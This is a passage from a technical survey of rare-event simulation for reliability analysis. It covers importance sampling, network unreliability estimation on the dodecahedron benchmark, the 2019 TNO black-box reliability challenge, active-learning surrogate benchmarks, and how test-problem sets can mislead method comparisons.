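| Typical estimate (exact value 2.57 × 10⁻⁷) | 5.99 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.57 × 10⁻⁷ |
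| Typical reported relative error | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| True relative error | 1,950% | 1.0% |

Simple biasing typically gives an estimate that is 43 times too low, because it includes only the probability of losing all four pumps. The variance estimate is off by a factor of about a billion. A single run in which the housing cracks first has a weight of 1 and would raise the failure probability estimate to 10⁻⁴. Simple biasing needs about 380 million runs to reach a true relative error of 10%, almost as many as crude Monte Carlo.

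Balanced failure biasing gives every possible failure the same probability, including when all parts are working. The first event is then equally likely to be a pump failure or a cracked housing, and about 100 runs give a 10% relative error.

Shahabuddin analysed this difference in *Importance Sampling for the Simulation of Highly Reliable Markovian Systems* (1994) by writing each failure rate as a constant times a power of a small number ε, while keeping repair rates fixed. In the example, ε = 10⁻³, the pumps fail at rate ε and the housing at rate ε³, so p is close to ε²/4. Shahabuddin proved that balanced biasing has bounded relative error as ε goes to zero. Simple biasing also has bounded relative error when all the failure probabilities are of the same order, but may not in unbalanced systems such as this one.

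The theorem assumes that the chain has no loop of likely moves that avoids the state with all parts working. Suppose biasing cuts the probability of such a loop from nearly 1 to nearly 1/2. Each lap then doubles the weight but only halves the probability of the path, so the variance can be infinite, as with wasted services in the tandem queue. *Path-ZVA* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, 2018) describes a remedy by Juneja and Shahabuddin that weakens the biasing after a likely move. It also introduces a method that searches the state graph for the most likely routes to failure and uses them to approximate the zero-variance distribution. This method has provably bounded relative error and explores only part of the state space.

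A bound can also be too large to be useful. On the computer with 24 disks, balanced biasing estimated the long-run fraction of time out of service to within 3.8% (a 90% interval) from 200,000 cycles, with a variance 167 times smaller than that of ordinary simulation. But Nicola and colleagues report that it did worse than ordinary simulation on a network with many spare components, where system failure takes many steps and the weights vary more with every step. They recommend balanced likelihood ratio methods for such systems. These methods set the sampling probabilities so that the factor from each repair cancels the factor from an earlier failure. No weight can then exceed 1, so the variance is never larger than with ordinary simulation.

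### What a valid confidence interval needs

An estimator with bounded relative error can still give a misleading confidence interval. Suppose one run in a million returns 1,000p and the others return about 0.999p, with a spread of 1%. The average is p, and the relative error of one run is only about 1. But a sample of 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of missing the large value. The estimate is then 0.999p with a reported relative error of 0.01%, so the true value is ten standard errors away.

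The usual interval assumes that the average of the runs is roughly normal. The Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the error of this assumption by a constant times

E|Y − p|³ / (σ³√n),

where Y is the result of one run, σ its standard deviation and n the number of runs. In the example, the ratio of the third moment to σ³ is about 1,000, so the bound is useless at n = 10,000. Tuffin (1999), in *Bounded normal approximation in simulations of highly reliable Markovian systems*, worked out when this ratio stays bounded as failures become rarer. For the failure-biasing schemes that Tuffin and colleagues study, this property implies bounded relative error, but the reverse is not true.

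A stronger requirement is that the variance estimate itself have bounded relative error, which depends on the fourth moment of Y. Blanchet, Glynn and colleagues (2007) point out in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation* that the variance is often harder to estimate than the mean.

A test problem with a known answer lets researchers check confidence intervals directly. Cancela, Rubino and Tuffin (2005), in *New Measures of Robustness in Rare Event Simulation*, repeat the whole simulation and record the lowest confidence level at which each interval contains the true value. If the intervals are valid, these levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On the cooling unit, nominal 95% intervals from simple biasing with 10,000 runs would contain the true value only about 0.4% of the time.

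### Networks whose links fail

In the static network problem, each link fails independently with probability q. The unreliability u is the probability that a chosen set of nodes, such as two terminals or all the nodes, is no longer connected.

Valiant showed in 1979 that the all-terminal problem is #P-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. At q = 1/2, for example, solving it amounts to counting, because all 2ᵐ patterns of working and failed links are equally likely and 2ᵐu of them disconnect the network. *On the Split Reliability of Graphs* (2023) notes that the two-terminal problem is just as hard.

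This result concerns how the work grows with network size, and does not rule out exact answers for particular graphs. A network with 30 links has about 1.07 billion patterns, which a computer can go through one by one. If Nₖ is the number of disconnecting patterns with k failed links, then

u = Σ Nₖ qᵏ(1 − q)^(m−k), over all k,

so one enumeration gives the answer for every q. Larger graphs may still be feasible if they are long and narrow, because a program can process the links in order and remember only how the nodes on the current boundary are connected.

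### The dodecahedron

The dodecahedron graph has 20 nodes, 30 links and three links at every node. *Reliability Estimation for Networks with Minimal Flow Demand and Random Link Capacities* (2018) calls it a standard benchmark. The terminals are opposite corners. For small q, almost all failures happen because all three links at one of the two terminals fail, so u is close to 2q³.

Counting larger cuts (sets of links whose failure separates the terminals) gives more digits. Six minimal cuts have four links and isolate a terminal together with one neighbour. Another 24 have five links. Of these, 18 isolate a terminal and two more nodes, and six isolate a pentagonal face containing a terminal. In six cases a three-link cut and a four-link cut fail together when five particular links fail, and these overlaps have to be subtracted. Continuing the count by one more power gives

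u = 2q³ + 6q⁴ + 18q⁵ + 89q⁶ + …

The table compares this series with estimates in Tuffin (2016), in *Some applications of importance sampling to dependability analysis*.

| q | Value from the series | Tuffin's estimate | 95% interval | Relative error of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2.0619 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0678 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0611 to 2.0744 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.17 |
| 10⁻³ | 2.0060 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.0076 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.0053 to 2.0099 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.057 |
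| 10⁻⁴ | 2.0006 × 10⁻¹² | 2.0007 × 10⁻¹² | 2.0000 to 2.0014 × 10⁻¹² | 0.017 |

All three intervals contain the correct value. At q = 0.1, where Tuffin's estimate is 2.90 × 10⁻³, four terms of the series are not enough, so a curator should enumerate the patterns.

Copies of the dodecahedron can be combined into larger problems with known answers. Three dodecahedra in parallel fail only if all three fail, so the unreliability is u³, where u is the unreliability of one dodecahedron. At q = 10⁻² this is 8.766 × 10⁻¹⁸, and Tuffin's estimate for the 90-link network is 8.7655 × 10⁻¹⁸.

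### Sampling links one at a time

Those estimates come from approximate zero-variance sampling, which L'Ecuyer, Rubino and colleagues (2011) proposed in *Approximate Zero-Variance Importance Sampling for Static Network Reliability Estimation*. The method decides the links in order and makes each one fail with probability

q û₀ / (q û₀ + (1 − q) û₁),

where û₀ and û₁ approximate the network's unreliability if this link fails or works, given the links already decided. With exact values, every run would return u. The approximation is the probability of the single most likely cut.

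On the dodecahedron, the method can start with a link at the first terminal. If the link fails, two more failures isolate that terminal, so û₀ = q². If it works, the most likely remaining cut is the three links at the other terminal, so û₁ = q³. The method therefore makes the first link fail with probability 1/(2 − q), or about one half. If it fails, the next link at the same terminal fails with probability 1/(1 + q − q²), which is nearly 1. If it works, the method later makes the three links at the other terminal fail almost every time. Each terminal is therefore isolated in about half of the runs, which is the right share because the two cuts are equally likely.

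The relative error always stays bounded as q goes to zero, and on the dodecahedron it tends to zero. Tuffin reports that a run takes 16 times as long as a crude Monte Carlo run. The graph can be simplified, for example by merging two parallel links into one. Doing this for both possible outcomes before deciding each link more than halved the relative error at q = 10⁻³ and roughly halved the computing time. Doing it only after each decision helped much less.

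The approximation is poor when failure comes from many cuts of similar probability. On the transport network of ANTEL, Uruguay's telephone company, the most likely cut has two links and probability q², but u is about 73q². The relative error of one run was over 100. An alternative based on the most reliable path between the terminals did better, and a tuned mixture of the two reduced the relative error to between 1.9 and 2.8. In a family of test networks with u held near 10⁻⁸, the most-likely-cut version also got worse as the number of links in the smallest cut grew. When the smallest cut had 200 links, its probability was only 1.8 × 10⁻³⁷.

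### Permutations, disjoint paths and splitting

Permutation Monte Carlo adds time to the static problem. Every link starts out failed and is repaired at a random, exponentially distributed time, with the rate chosen so that the link is still down at time 1 with probability q. The method samples only the order of the repairs, then calculates the exact probability, given that order, that the network is still disconnected at time 1.

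This calculation is short when all links have the same q. If the c-th link to return connects the terminals of the dodecahedron, they are disconnected at time 1 exactly when at least 31 − c links are still down, an event with a binomial probability. The largest possible c is 28, which occurs only if the last three links to return are the three at one terminal. The chance of such an order is 2/4,060, or one in 2,030, and each one contributes about 4,060q³. The relative variance of one run is therefore about 2,030 for every small q, which is bounded but not small. A refinement called the turnip method also discards links between nodes that are already connected, since their return can no longer matter.

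Cancela and colleagues analyse a simpler approach that saves time instead of reducing the variance per draw. It uses a set of paths between the terminals that share no links. The network is connected as long as one of these paths works, so a program can sample how many draws occur before the next one in which every path is broken, and skip them. The dodecahedron has three disjoint paths of five links. All three are broken with probability close to (5q)³ = 125q³, and the network fails in about 2/125 of these cases. For a given number of draws, including skipped ones, the relative error is the same as for crude Monte Carlo and is therefore unbounded, but the computing time needed for a given accuracy stays bounded.

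| Method, dodecahedron with q = 10⁻³ | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo | 50 billion |
| Permutation Monte Carlo | about 200,000 |
| Disjoint paths | about 6,200 networks built |
| Approximate zero-variance sampling | 1 |

This ranking is specific to a small graph with two obvious bottlenecks. In large networks, the important orders become so rare that sampling them with permutation Monte Carlo is itself a rare-event problem. *Static Network Reliability Estimation via Generalized Splitting* (Botev and colleagues, 2013) applies generalized splitting to networks, using the return times as well as their order. The method defines each intermediate event as the terminals still being disconnected at one of a series of earlier times. It resamples the return times at each stage, much as subset simulation resamples its inputs.

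Botev, L'Ecuyer and colleagues (2015), in *Static network reliability estimation under the Marshall-Olkin copula*, say generalized splitting handles several thousand links with u below 10⁻¹⁵. For moderate networks with extremely small u, they prefer approximate zero-variance sampling or the turnip method. Accounting for computing time can also change how the methods rank. *Reliability Estimation for Networks with Minimal Flow Demand and Random Link Capacities* studies a related problem on a 60-link grid with random link capacities. It reports that a permutation method had the smallest relative error, but splitting had the best accuracy for a given amount of computing.

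The 2015 paper also drops the assumption that links fail independently, by adding shocks that disable several links at once. Such shocks can affect the result far more than the choice of estimator. On the dodecahedron with q = 10⁻³, a shock with probability 10⁻⁶ that disables all three links at one terminal would raise u by a factor of about 500.

### Methods with proved guarantees

In 1995, Karger found an algorithm that estimates the all-terminal unreliability u to within any chosen relative error with high probability. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network, however small u is. If u is fairly large, crude Monte Carlo is enough. If u is small, the network almost always disconnects because a cut close to the minimum size fails, and a network with n nodes has only polynomially many such cuts. If the smallest cut has λ links and each link fails with probability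 q, u lies between q^λ and n²q^λ. In the dodecahedron, three link failures can isolate any of the 20 nodes, so u is about 20q³, between the bounds of q³ and 400q³.

Later papers made the algorithm faster. *Beyond the Quadratic Time Barrier for Network Unreliability* (Cen, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first version that takes fewer than n² steps, and *Network Unreliability in Almost-Linear Time* (Cen, Li and Panigrahi, 2025) cut the time to nearly proportional to the number of links m. The last column omits constants and slowly growing factors.

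| Algorithm | Growth of running time | n = 1,000, m = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Karger's original | mn⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Harris and Srinivasan, 2018 | n³ | 10⁹ |
| Karger, 2020 | n² | 10⁶ |
| Cen, He and colleagues | m + n^1.5 | 35,000 |
| Cen, Li and Panigrahi | m | 3,000 |

These growth rates are a poor guide to practical speed. In one case of the 2025 algorithm, the ratio of the estimate's second moment to its squared mean is at most (log n)^(C log log n), where C is an unspecified constant. At n = 1,000 this bound is 42 if C = 1 and about 74,000 if C = 3, and the number of repetitions grows with it. For graphs as small as the usual benchmarks, enumeration or approximate zero-variance sampling is more practical.

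Karger's argument also does not work for two terminals, because the number of smallest cuts can then grow exponentially. If k separate two-link paths join the terminals, every choice of one link per path is a smallest cut, so there are 2ᵏ smallest cuts. Paredes, Dueñas-Osorio, Meel and Vardi give a method that works for any set of terminals. They translate the network into a logical formula and pass it to an approximate counter of solutions, which guarantees a chosen relative error with a chosen probability. The running time has no similar guarantee, because the counter relies on a solver that can take exponential time in the worst case.

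Sampling can provide a similar guarantee if the relative variance has a proven bound. Cen and colleagues use a standard method that splits the runs into batches, averages each batch and takes the median of the averages. For permutation Monte Carlo on the dodecahedron, the relative variance is about 2,030, so by Chebyshev's inequality the average of 812,000 runs is within 10% of u at least 75% of the time. The median of 25 such averages is then outside that range less than 0.4% of the time. This takes about 20 million runs, roughly 12 times as many as the normal approximation suggests, but the guarantee does not depend on a variance estimated from the sample.

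## Comparison studies and the black-box challenge of 2019

In 2019 the Dutch research organisation TNO ran a contest that it believed was the first in structural reliability to hide the limit-state functions from participants. Researchers who test a method on a benchmark problem usually know the answer in advance, and they choose the problem, set the method's options and decide which runs to report. Entrants in TNO's contest had none of these advantages. According to TNO's *Introduction*, earlier comparison studies disclosed only final results and let analysts explore each problem to an unrealistic degree.

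### How the contest worked

The idea for the black-box challenge came out of a workshop in Delft in January 2018. TNO's structural reliability department selected the problems and kept them secret until it announced the results. The contest ran from 28 March to 4 December 2019. TNO's *Challenge problems* lists 16 problems with a single limit-state function, among them RP24, RP54, RP63 and RP107, and 11 systems with several components, among them RP57, RP89 and RP110. Entrants could use unlimited function evaluations to practise on three tutorial problems, but no more than 10,000 on each contest problem.

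An entrant's program sent input values to a server over the internet and received the value of g. For a system, the server also returned the value of each component, but TNO did not reveal how the components combined. TNO's *Frequently asked questions* pointed entrants to a file that gave the number of inputs and their distributions. According to TNO's *Server interaction*, entrants submitted a reliability index β instead of a probability, and could also submit the direction of the design point and indices for the components. The server recorded every point an entrant evaluated.

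The limit of 10,000 evaluations was tight for the problems with the rarest failures. On RP107, where p is 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, subset simulation with 1,000 points per level takes about 6,400 evaluations, so an entrant could not run it a second time to check the result. Failure is common enough on RP53, RP55, RP57 and RP60 for crude Monte Carlo to reach a 10% relative error within the limit.

Some of the functions contained iterative calculations that could fail to converge, as a finite element analysis can, and the server then returned a missing value. For the single-function set, TNO promised that there would be no missing values at reasonable inputs where the system was safe. A missing value at a reasonable input therefore indicated failure, and an estimator that discarded such points would underestimate p. If 10,000 draws gave 20 ordinary failures and 10 missing values, discarding the missing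 values would lower the estimate from 0.003 to about 0.002. TNO made no such promise for the systems, so entrants had to decide what a missing value meant.

### What hiding the function prevents

A researcher who knows the reference answer can make a method look much better than it is, even if every reported run is genuine. Suppose a method's estimates are normally distributed around the reference value with a standard deviation of 30% of that value. A single run is typically off by about 20%. If the researcher makes five runs and reports the one closest to the reference, the typical error drops to about 5%. Adjusting the settings until the answer looks right has a similar effect, and the extra runs seldom appear in the reported number of function evaluations. An entrant in a blind contest can also make five runs, but all their function evaluations are counted, and the entrant can't tell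 which run is best.

Hiding the function also stops an analyst from fitting the method to the geometry. On RP110, dividing the plane into bins helped subset simulation only when the bins were well chosen, and choosing them well is easy for someone who has seen the formula.

TNO modelled its contest on BBComp, an optimisation competition that Ilya Loshchilov and Tobias Glasmachers organised from 2015 to 2019. Each BBComp participant had one attempt per problem and could use any method, including manual search, so the organisers described it as a contest between participants more than between algorithms. TNO's results are likewise an imperfect measure of the methods used, since a skilled team can do well with a mediocre method.

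Secrecy is even more important in a contest to estimate a probability than in an optimisation contest. Participants in an optimisation contest know their score, because it is the lowest value they have found, but participants estimating a probability have no such feedback. BBComp did not release the scores of standard methods while a competition was running, because a participant with a true black box would not have them. In a reliability contest, publishing the β from a good standard method would come close to revealing the answer.

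TNO did not fully conceal the contest problems. RP33 was both a tutorial problem and one of the 11 contest systems. Entrants did not have its formula, but during the tutorial they could evaluate it as often as they liked, and about 39,000 draws would have given its failure probability to within 10%. Some entrants might also have recognised a published function from its inputs. RP24 has two normal inputs with mean 10 and standard deviation 3, and g is exactly 2.5 when both are at their means, so a single evaluation at that point would have confirmed a guess. TNO's *Participation* allowed each person to register only once and prohibited sharing results, but these rules could not stop an entrant from recognising a function.

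### What TNO published

rprepo presents the results in three plots. One compares the submitted reliability indices with the reference for each problem, and the other two add the number of function evaluations, one for each problem set. TNO removed the participants' names. A reader can therefore see how far the submissions were from the reference and how many evaluations they used, but cannot tell which algorithm produced which point. That rules out the most useful question for a practitioner, namely which methods were reliable across many problems.

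Errors in the reference values could also mislead a reader. If the line for RP31 uses the repository's probability, it is at β = 3.57, but the exact value is 2.72, so a perfect entry would appear 24% too low.

The plots give no rule for weighing accuracy against the number of evaluations. An entrant who used 200 evaluations and missed β by 3% might rank above or below one who used 8,000 and missed it by 0.1%. Under BBComp's explicit rule, the entrant ranked k out of n received log((n + 1)/2) − log k points if k was below n/2, and otherwise none. With ten entrants, first place was worth 1.70 points, second place 1.01 and fifth place nothing. The BBComp organisers admitted that any such rule is partly arbitrary, but entrants at least know what to aim for when there is one. TNO's rules for participants contained no such formula, so some entrants may have used more evaluations to improve accuracy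 while others tried to use fewer.

One team, Moustapha and colleagues from ETH Zurich, has identified its own entry. In an appendix to their benchmark paper, they report that it was the most efficient on 24 of the 27 problems. This is good evidence for their approach, since they did not know the functions or the answers, but no one else can confirm the result from the anonymous plots.

Participants explained their algorithms at a second workshop in Delft in February 2020. TNO planned to publish a short report and journal papers, and asked for volunteers to run the next challenge. The site's footer is dated 2022, but the results page still lists these plans as future work, and no full analysis or second round appears to have followed. Rozsas and Slobbe (2019), in *Repository and Black-box reliability challenge 2019*, invite others to keep using the server, but the functions are now public,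 so a new test on them would not be blind.

### How active learning saves function evaluations

The ETH entry used active learning, which replaces most runs of the real model with a surrogate and chooses the remaining runs in a loop, one or a few at a time. The usual surrogate is Kriging, also called Gaussian process regression. For any input x, it gives a prediction m(x) of the limit-state function and a standard deviation s(x) for the prediction error.

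1. Run the real model at a small number of points spread over the input space.
2. Fit the surrogate to the results.
3. Estimate the failure probability on the surrogate, using crude Monte Carlo, importance sampling or subset simulation. This costs no function evaluations.
4. If the estimate has settled, stop. Otherwise, use a learning function to find the point where another run would be most informative, run the real model there and return to step 2.

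The best-known learning function is U(x) = |m(x)|/s(x). Only the sign of g matters for the failure probability, and Φ(−U) is the surrogate's estimate of the chance that its predicted sign is wrong. A point with m = 0.4 and s = 0.2 has U = 2 and a 2.3% chance of a wrong sign. A point with m = 2 and s = 0.8 has four times the uncertainty, but its U is 2.5 and the chance is only 0.6%. The loop runs the real model at the first point because its U is lower. This rule concentrates runs near the predicted failure boundary and can leave large errors elsewhere.

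A surrogate can require far fewer function evaluations than crude Monte Carlo when the function is simple. RP22 is a quadratic function of two inputs with six coefficients, so a quadratic surrogate fitted to six suitable points reproduces it exactly. The surrogate then gives the failure probability to any desired accuracy with no further evaluations of RP22, whereas crude Monte Carlo needs about 23,700 for a 10% relative error. Many standard test functions are low-degree polynomials, which favours methods of this kind.

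The weak point is the surrogate's estimate of its own error, which depends on assumptions about how smoothly the function varies. On RP110, a surrogate fitted only to points on the gentle slope of the more important component may extend that slope, which would put failure at u₁ = 8.5 instead of 4. If the estimated error is also small there, U is large and the loop has no basis for sampling there.

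### The ETH Zurich benchmark

Moustapha and colleagues surveyed the literature and found that most published active-learning methods modify one or more parts of two earlier ones, efficient global reliability analysis and active Kriging Monte Carlo simulation. They therefore split the active-learning loop into four interchangeable parts: the surrogate, the algorithm that estimates the failure probability, the learning function and the stopping rule. They built 39 strategies from these parts and ran each one 15 times on each of 20 problems, for a total of 11,700 runs. They report more than 12,000 runs for the whole study.

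They scored the strategies in three ways:

- accuracy, measured by the relative error in β
- the number of function evaluations, counting an answer as acceptable if its β was within 5% of the reference
- a measure that combines accuracy and effort

PC-Kriging with subset simulation and the U function did best overall. PC-Kriging fits a polynomial to the broad shape of the limit-state function and uses Kriging to model the remaining error, so it suits both near-polynomial functions and functions with local irregularities.

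Subset simulation helps because the surrogate can learn only from points in its candidate pool. A pool of 100,000 crude Monte Carlo draws will almost certainly contain no point in a failure region with a probability of 10⁻⁷, so the loop may never run the model there. Subset simulation moves the points towards failure, which gives the learning function better candidates. Evaluating the surrogate takes little computation, so an analyst can also use far more than the usual 500 or 1,000 points per level. On RP110 with the exact function, a run with 100,000 points per level would be expected to have about 100 seeds in the region that a run with 500 points usually loses.

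Moustapha and colleagues conclude that the surrogate was never the main cause of a strategy's failure. RP63, one of the hard cases, illustrates this. Its limit-state function has 100 inputs but only 101 polynomial terms: a constant, one linear term and 99 squares. Yet standard importance sampling cannot solve the problem, even with a perfect surrogate. Active-learning strategies therefore share the weaknesses of the estimators they use.

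This conclusion probably depends on the choice of problems. Many of the functions are smooth and simple, and a surrogate should have more trouble with the kink in RP110 or with a structure that suddenly buckles. Fifteen repetitions are also too few to reliably detect a strategy's occasional failures. A strategy that fails in one run out of 20 has a 46% chance of completing all 15 without a failure.

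The benchmark treated each problem as a single function, although some of the functions combined several components. *Reliability analysis of arbitrary systems based on active learning* (2023) extends the approach to systems whose components are available separately. The method groups the failure points it finds to identify the different ways the system can fail, and uses sensitivity analysis to choose which components to run more. Its learning function does not require the analyst to specify how the components combine, information that TNO withheld from entrants.

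Other researchers have focused on how to score the methods. *Metric Systems for Performance Evaluation of Active Learning Kriging Configurations* proposes six scoring systems, on the grounds that researchers have put far more work into new learning functions than into how the parts of a method interact. A 2026 project at the Technical University of Munich cites the ETH benchmark and plans a Python framework with fixed problems, reference solutions and evaluation budgets. It would also measure how sensitive a method is to its settings, which a comparison of carefully tuned methods can easily miss.

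### Scoring the reliability index or the probability

The rarer the failure, the wider the range of probability estimates that a 5% tolerance on β accepts.

| True β | True probability | Lowest accepted | Highest accepted | Largest accepted factor of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.28 × 10⁻² | 1.79 × 10⁻² | 2.87 × 10⁻² | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.19 × 10⁻³ | 1.7 |
| 4 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.33 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 |
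| 4.8 | 7.93 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.4 |

For rare failures, a method can make the mistakes that the test functions were designed to expose and still fall within this tolerance. On the four-branch system with k = 7/√2, a method that misses both straight branches gives β = 2.92 instead of 2.84. This is an error of 2.6%, so the method passes despite finding only half of the failure regions. A method that finds only one of two equally likely failure regions also passes if the system's failure probability is below about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴.

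The criterion is much stricter for some problems than for others, as crude Monte Carlo shows. With 10,000 draws and p = 10⁻⁴, the expected number of failures is one. An estimate based on one or two failures has a β within 5% of the true value, so the method passes 55% of the time despite a relative error of 100%. For RP55, where p = 0.56 and β is only −0.15, 10,000 draws estimate the probability with a relative error of 0.9%, but the method would fail the criterion 55% of the time because 5% of such a small β is a tiny margin.

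There are still good reasons to report β. Structural design codes commonly state their targets as reliability indices, and the difference between failure probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ may have little effect on a design. Small errors in the reference value also matter less when results are compared in β. But if an owner or insurer multiplies the failure probability by the cost of a failure, a threefold error in p becomes a threefold error in the expected loss.

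The ratio of the estimate to the true probability is a better score than β for comparing estimators, preferably on a logarithmic scale, so that estimates three times too high and three times too low count equally. An error of a factor of two then counts the same however rare the failure is. Both scores need a separate rule for estimates of zero, where the logarithm and β are infinite. A study can easily publish both, since they are calculated from the same estimate. The choice of score can change which methods count as successful, particularly on problems with several failure regions.

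### The NASA and DNV challenge of 2025

NASA and DNV, a Norwegian risk management company, ran another challenge with a hidden model from January to March 2025. Teams received a compiled simulation program that they could run but not read. It took eight inputs and a random seed. Two inputs varied at random, three were fixed but unknown, and three were design settings that the team chose. Each team could also request 100 samples from a synthetic "real system" for each of ten combinations of design settings.

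The main difficulty in the 2025 challenge was that teams had to infer the input distributions and unknown inputs from limited data, and then choose designs that performed well or rarely failed. TNO had given entrants the exact input distributions, so each of its problems had one correct failure probability. The 2025 challenge's public page provides no reference failure probabilities, although the organisers could in principle calculate them, because the "real system" is itself a simulation.

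One entry shows how much the answer depends on how the unknown inputs are inferred. In *Taking on the NASA and DNV Challenge 2025*, Manque, Fritsch and colleagues (2025) inferred the three unknown inputs with two methods. For two of the inputs, the second method's best estimate was outside the first method's 95% interval. As a precaution, they used the second method's wider ranges to choose designs. For each candidate design, they ran subset simulation at 100 plausible settings of the unknown inputs and recorded the range of failure probabilities.

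For their most reliable design, the failure probability ranged from 2.94 × 10⁻¹² to 1.38 × 10⁻⁵, a factor of almost five million. The corresponding reliability indices are 6.9 and 4.2. Most of this spread presumably comes from not knowing the inputs, since it is far larger than the ordinary scatter of subset simulation. A more accurate estimator would therefore have narrowed it very little. The challenge resembles the work of an engineer with little data more closely than TNO's does, but one cannot tell from a team's final interval whether its rare-event estimator was accurate.

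## How a set of test problems can mislead

A good score on a set of test problems helps an engineer only if the method does about as well on other problems. It may not, because authors choose examples that suit their method or tune it on well-known functions, because the set differs from problems in practice, or because an average hides a few very large errors.

### Choosing the examples

Suppose two methods are equally good, so that chance decides which one does better on each function. A given method would then win on five functions out of five only 3% of the time, so a paper that reports this result looks convincing. But if an author tries 12 functions, the method will win on at least five of them 81% of the time, and the author can leave out the rest.

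Authors are often free to choose their own test problems. *A Prescription of Methodological Guidelines for Comparing Bio-inspired Optimization Algorithms* (2020) notes that in many optimisation papers, authors assemble their own test set from well-known functions. *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (2018) describes a survey of seven computational science journals, which found that papers introducing a method very often named it the winner and apparently never reported negatively on it. Journals contribute to this pattern because a new method that outperforms no existing method is hard to publish.

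A more direct test is to evaluate a new method on someone else's study design. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) tested four methods this way, and three performed worse than in their original papers. Four methods are too few for a general conclusion, and the paper does not assume that anyone rigged the original studies. Researchers who are free to choose the data, the competitors and the criteria can easily end up with a design that favors their own method.

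*On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) recommends treating the evaluation in a paper that introduces a method as provisional. Such a paper can still contain fair evidence about older methods. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) suggests ignoring the new method and comparing only the older ones, because the new method's authors have little stake in which of those performs best.

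### Tuning on familiar functions

Overfitting to a benchmark means adapting a method so closely to the test functions that its scores on them overstate its performance on other problems. Nobody appears to have measured this directly for reliability methods. A study could do so by running published methods, with their published settings, on altered versions of the standard functions and recording any drop in performance.

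Teixeira, Nogal and O'Connor (2021) provide indirect evidence of overfitting to test problems in their review, *Adaptive approaches in metamodel-based reliability analysis*. They compared published results for surrogate methods on four common examples. On one of them, the four-branch system, every reported error was below 4%, and most were about as large as the sampling error, so researchers now compete over small reductions in the number of function evaluations. They also found few applications to real engineering problems, and they point out that the high-dimensional example gives every input equal influence, which is rare in practice. Overfitting could explain these findings, but so could real progress on problems that have become too easy.

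Selective reporting is also hard to rule out, because the choice of score can change the winner. When Moustapha and colleagues ranked their 39 strategies by function evaluations, the best one used the expected feasibility function to choose new points and stopped when β stabilized. When ranked by accuracy, the best one used the U function and a stricter stopping rule. They published both rankings, but an author who published only one could choose the winner. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) warns that even neutral studies leave many such choices open.

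Sepúlveda Astudillo and Faber (2019), in *Benchmark of Emerging Structural Reliability Methods*, compared five methods on static, time-dependent and dynamic problems. They first checked which methods applied to each category, so the comparison would not hide the problems a method could not handle. This check does not control for tuning to familiar test problems. Jeon and colleagues avoided familiar functions by writing 20 new ones, but one of them is also the worked example in their description of the software. They also used the rule that had labelled the training examples to decide which type of method was right for each problem, so the software could score well on that part of the test by reproducing the rule.

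Optimisation researchers have directly measured how test problems can mislead, which reliability researchers have not. Many classic optimisation functions have their lowest point at or near the centre of the search range, which favours algorithms that are drawn to the centre. Kůdela (2023), in *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use*, ran 90 algorithms on 13 functions, then shifted each function by 10% of its range and ran them again. For 47 of the 90, the error grew by a factor of more than ten (geometric mean).

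Shifting the functions can reverse a comparison between algorithms. On the original functions, the Runge Kutta optimiser beat LSHADE, an established competition method, on six functions, tied on four and lost on three. On the shifted functions, LSHADE won all 13. In *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets*, Ambrosini (2026) found that shifting and rotating the functions reversed the rank of Harris hawks optimisation, which Kůdela had also flagged.

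The failure regions of standard reliability functions often lie along an axis, as in RP31, RP63 and RP110, or along a diagonal, as in RP107 and the four-branch system. A method could benefit from this alignment, but it is unknown whether any published method does.

### What the 27 challenge problems cover

The table sorts the 2019 challenge problems by number of inputs and failure probability, using the corrected probabilities where the repository's are wrong.

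| Number of inputs | Above 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | Below 10⁻⁵ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 to 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 10 to 21 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 100 or 225 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 5 | 27 |

Six problems have failure probabilities below 10⁻⁵ in rprepo's list, counting RP25 at its listed value of 6.14 × 10⁻⁶. Eleven are above 10⁻³ whether we use the listed or the corrected values, because the corrections move RP14 out of that group and RP31 into it. One of the eleven is RP55, listed at 0.36, so its failures are not rare.

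The problems have a median of three inputs, and only RP202 has more than 100. On the 11 problems with failure probabilities above 10⁻³, crude Monte Carlo reaches a relative error of 20% or better within the limit of 10,000 evaluations, so entrants had little need for a special method. No problem with a failure probability below 10⁻⁵ has more than ten inputs, and the only one with ten is RP107, whose failure boundary is a plane, so FORM solves it exactly.

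Twenty-one of the problems are formulas, and only three run a full finite element model. All 27 have independent inputs, so the set cannot test for mistakes in handling loads that tend to rise together. The choice of sources favours some methods over others. Five problems come from Grooteman's paper on directional importance sampling, and two come from Breitung's counterexamples to subset simulation.

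Nobody has a census of practical reliability problems to check the set against. BBComp's organisers concede that choosing test problems almost unavoidably introduces some arbitrary bias. Still, an engineer whose problem has 50 correlated inputs and a failure probability near 10⁻⁶ will find nothing similar among the set's 27 problems.

### Errors that an average hides

Suppose method A is 10% off on each of the 27 problems. Method B is 1% off on 26 of them, but on the last it misses a failure region and returns a hundredth of the true probability. B's mean relative error is 4.6%, less than half of A's, because an underestimate cannot have a relative error above 100%. Averaging the logarithms of the error factors ranks A first, with a typical factor of 1.10 against 1.20 for B, but this average still doesn't show that one of B's answers was wrong by a factor of 100.

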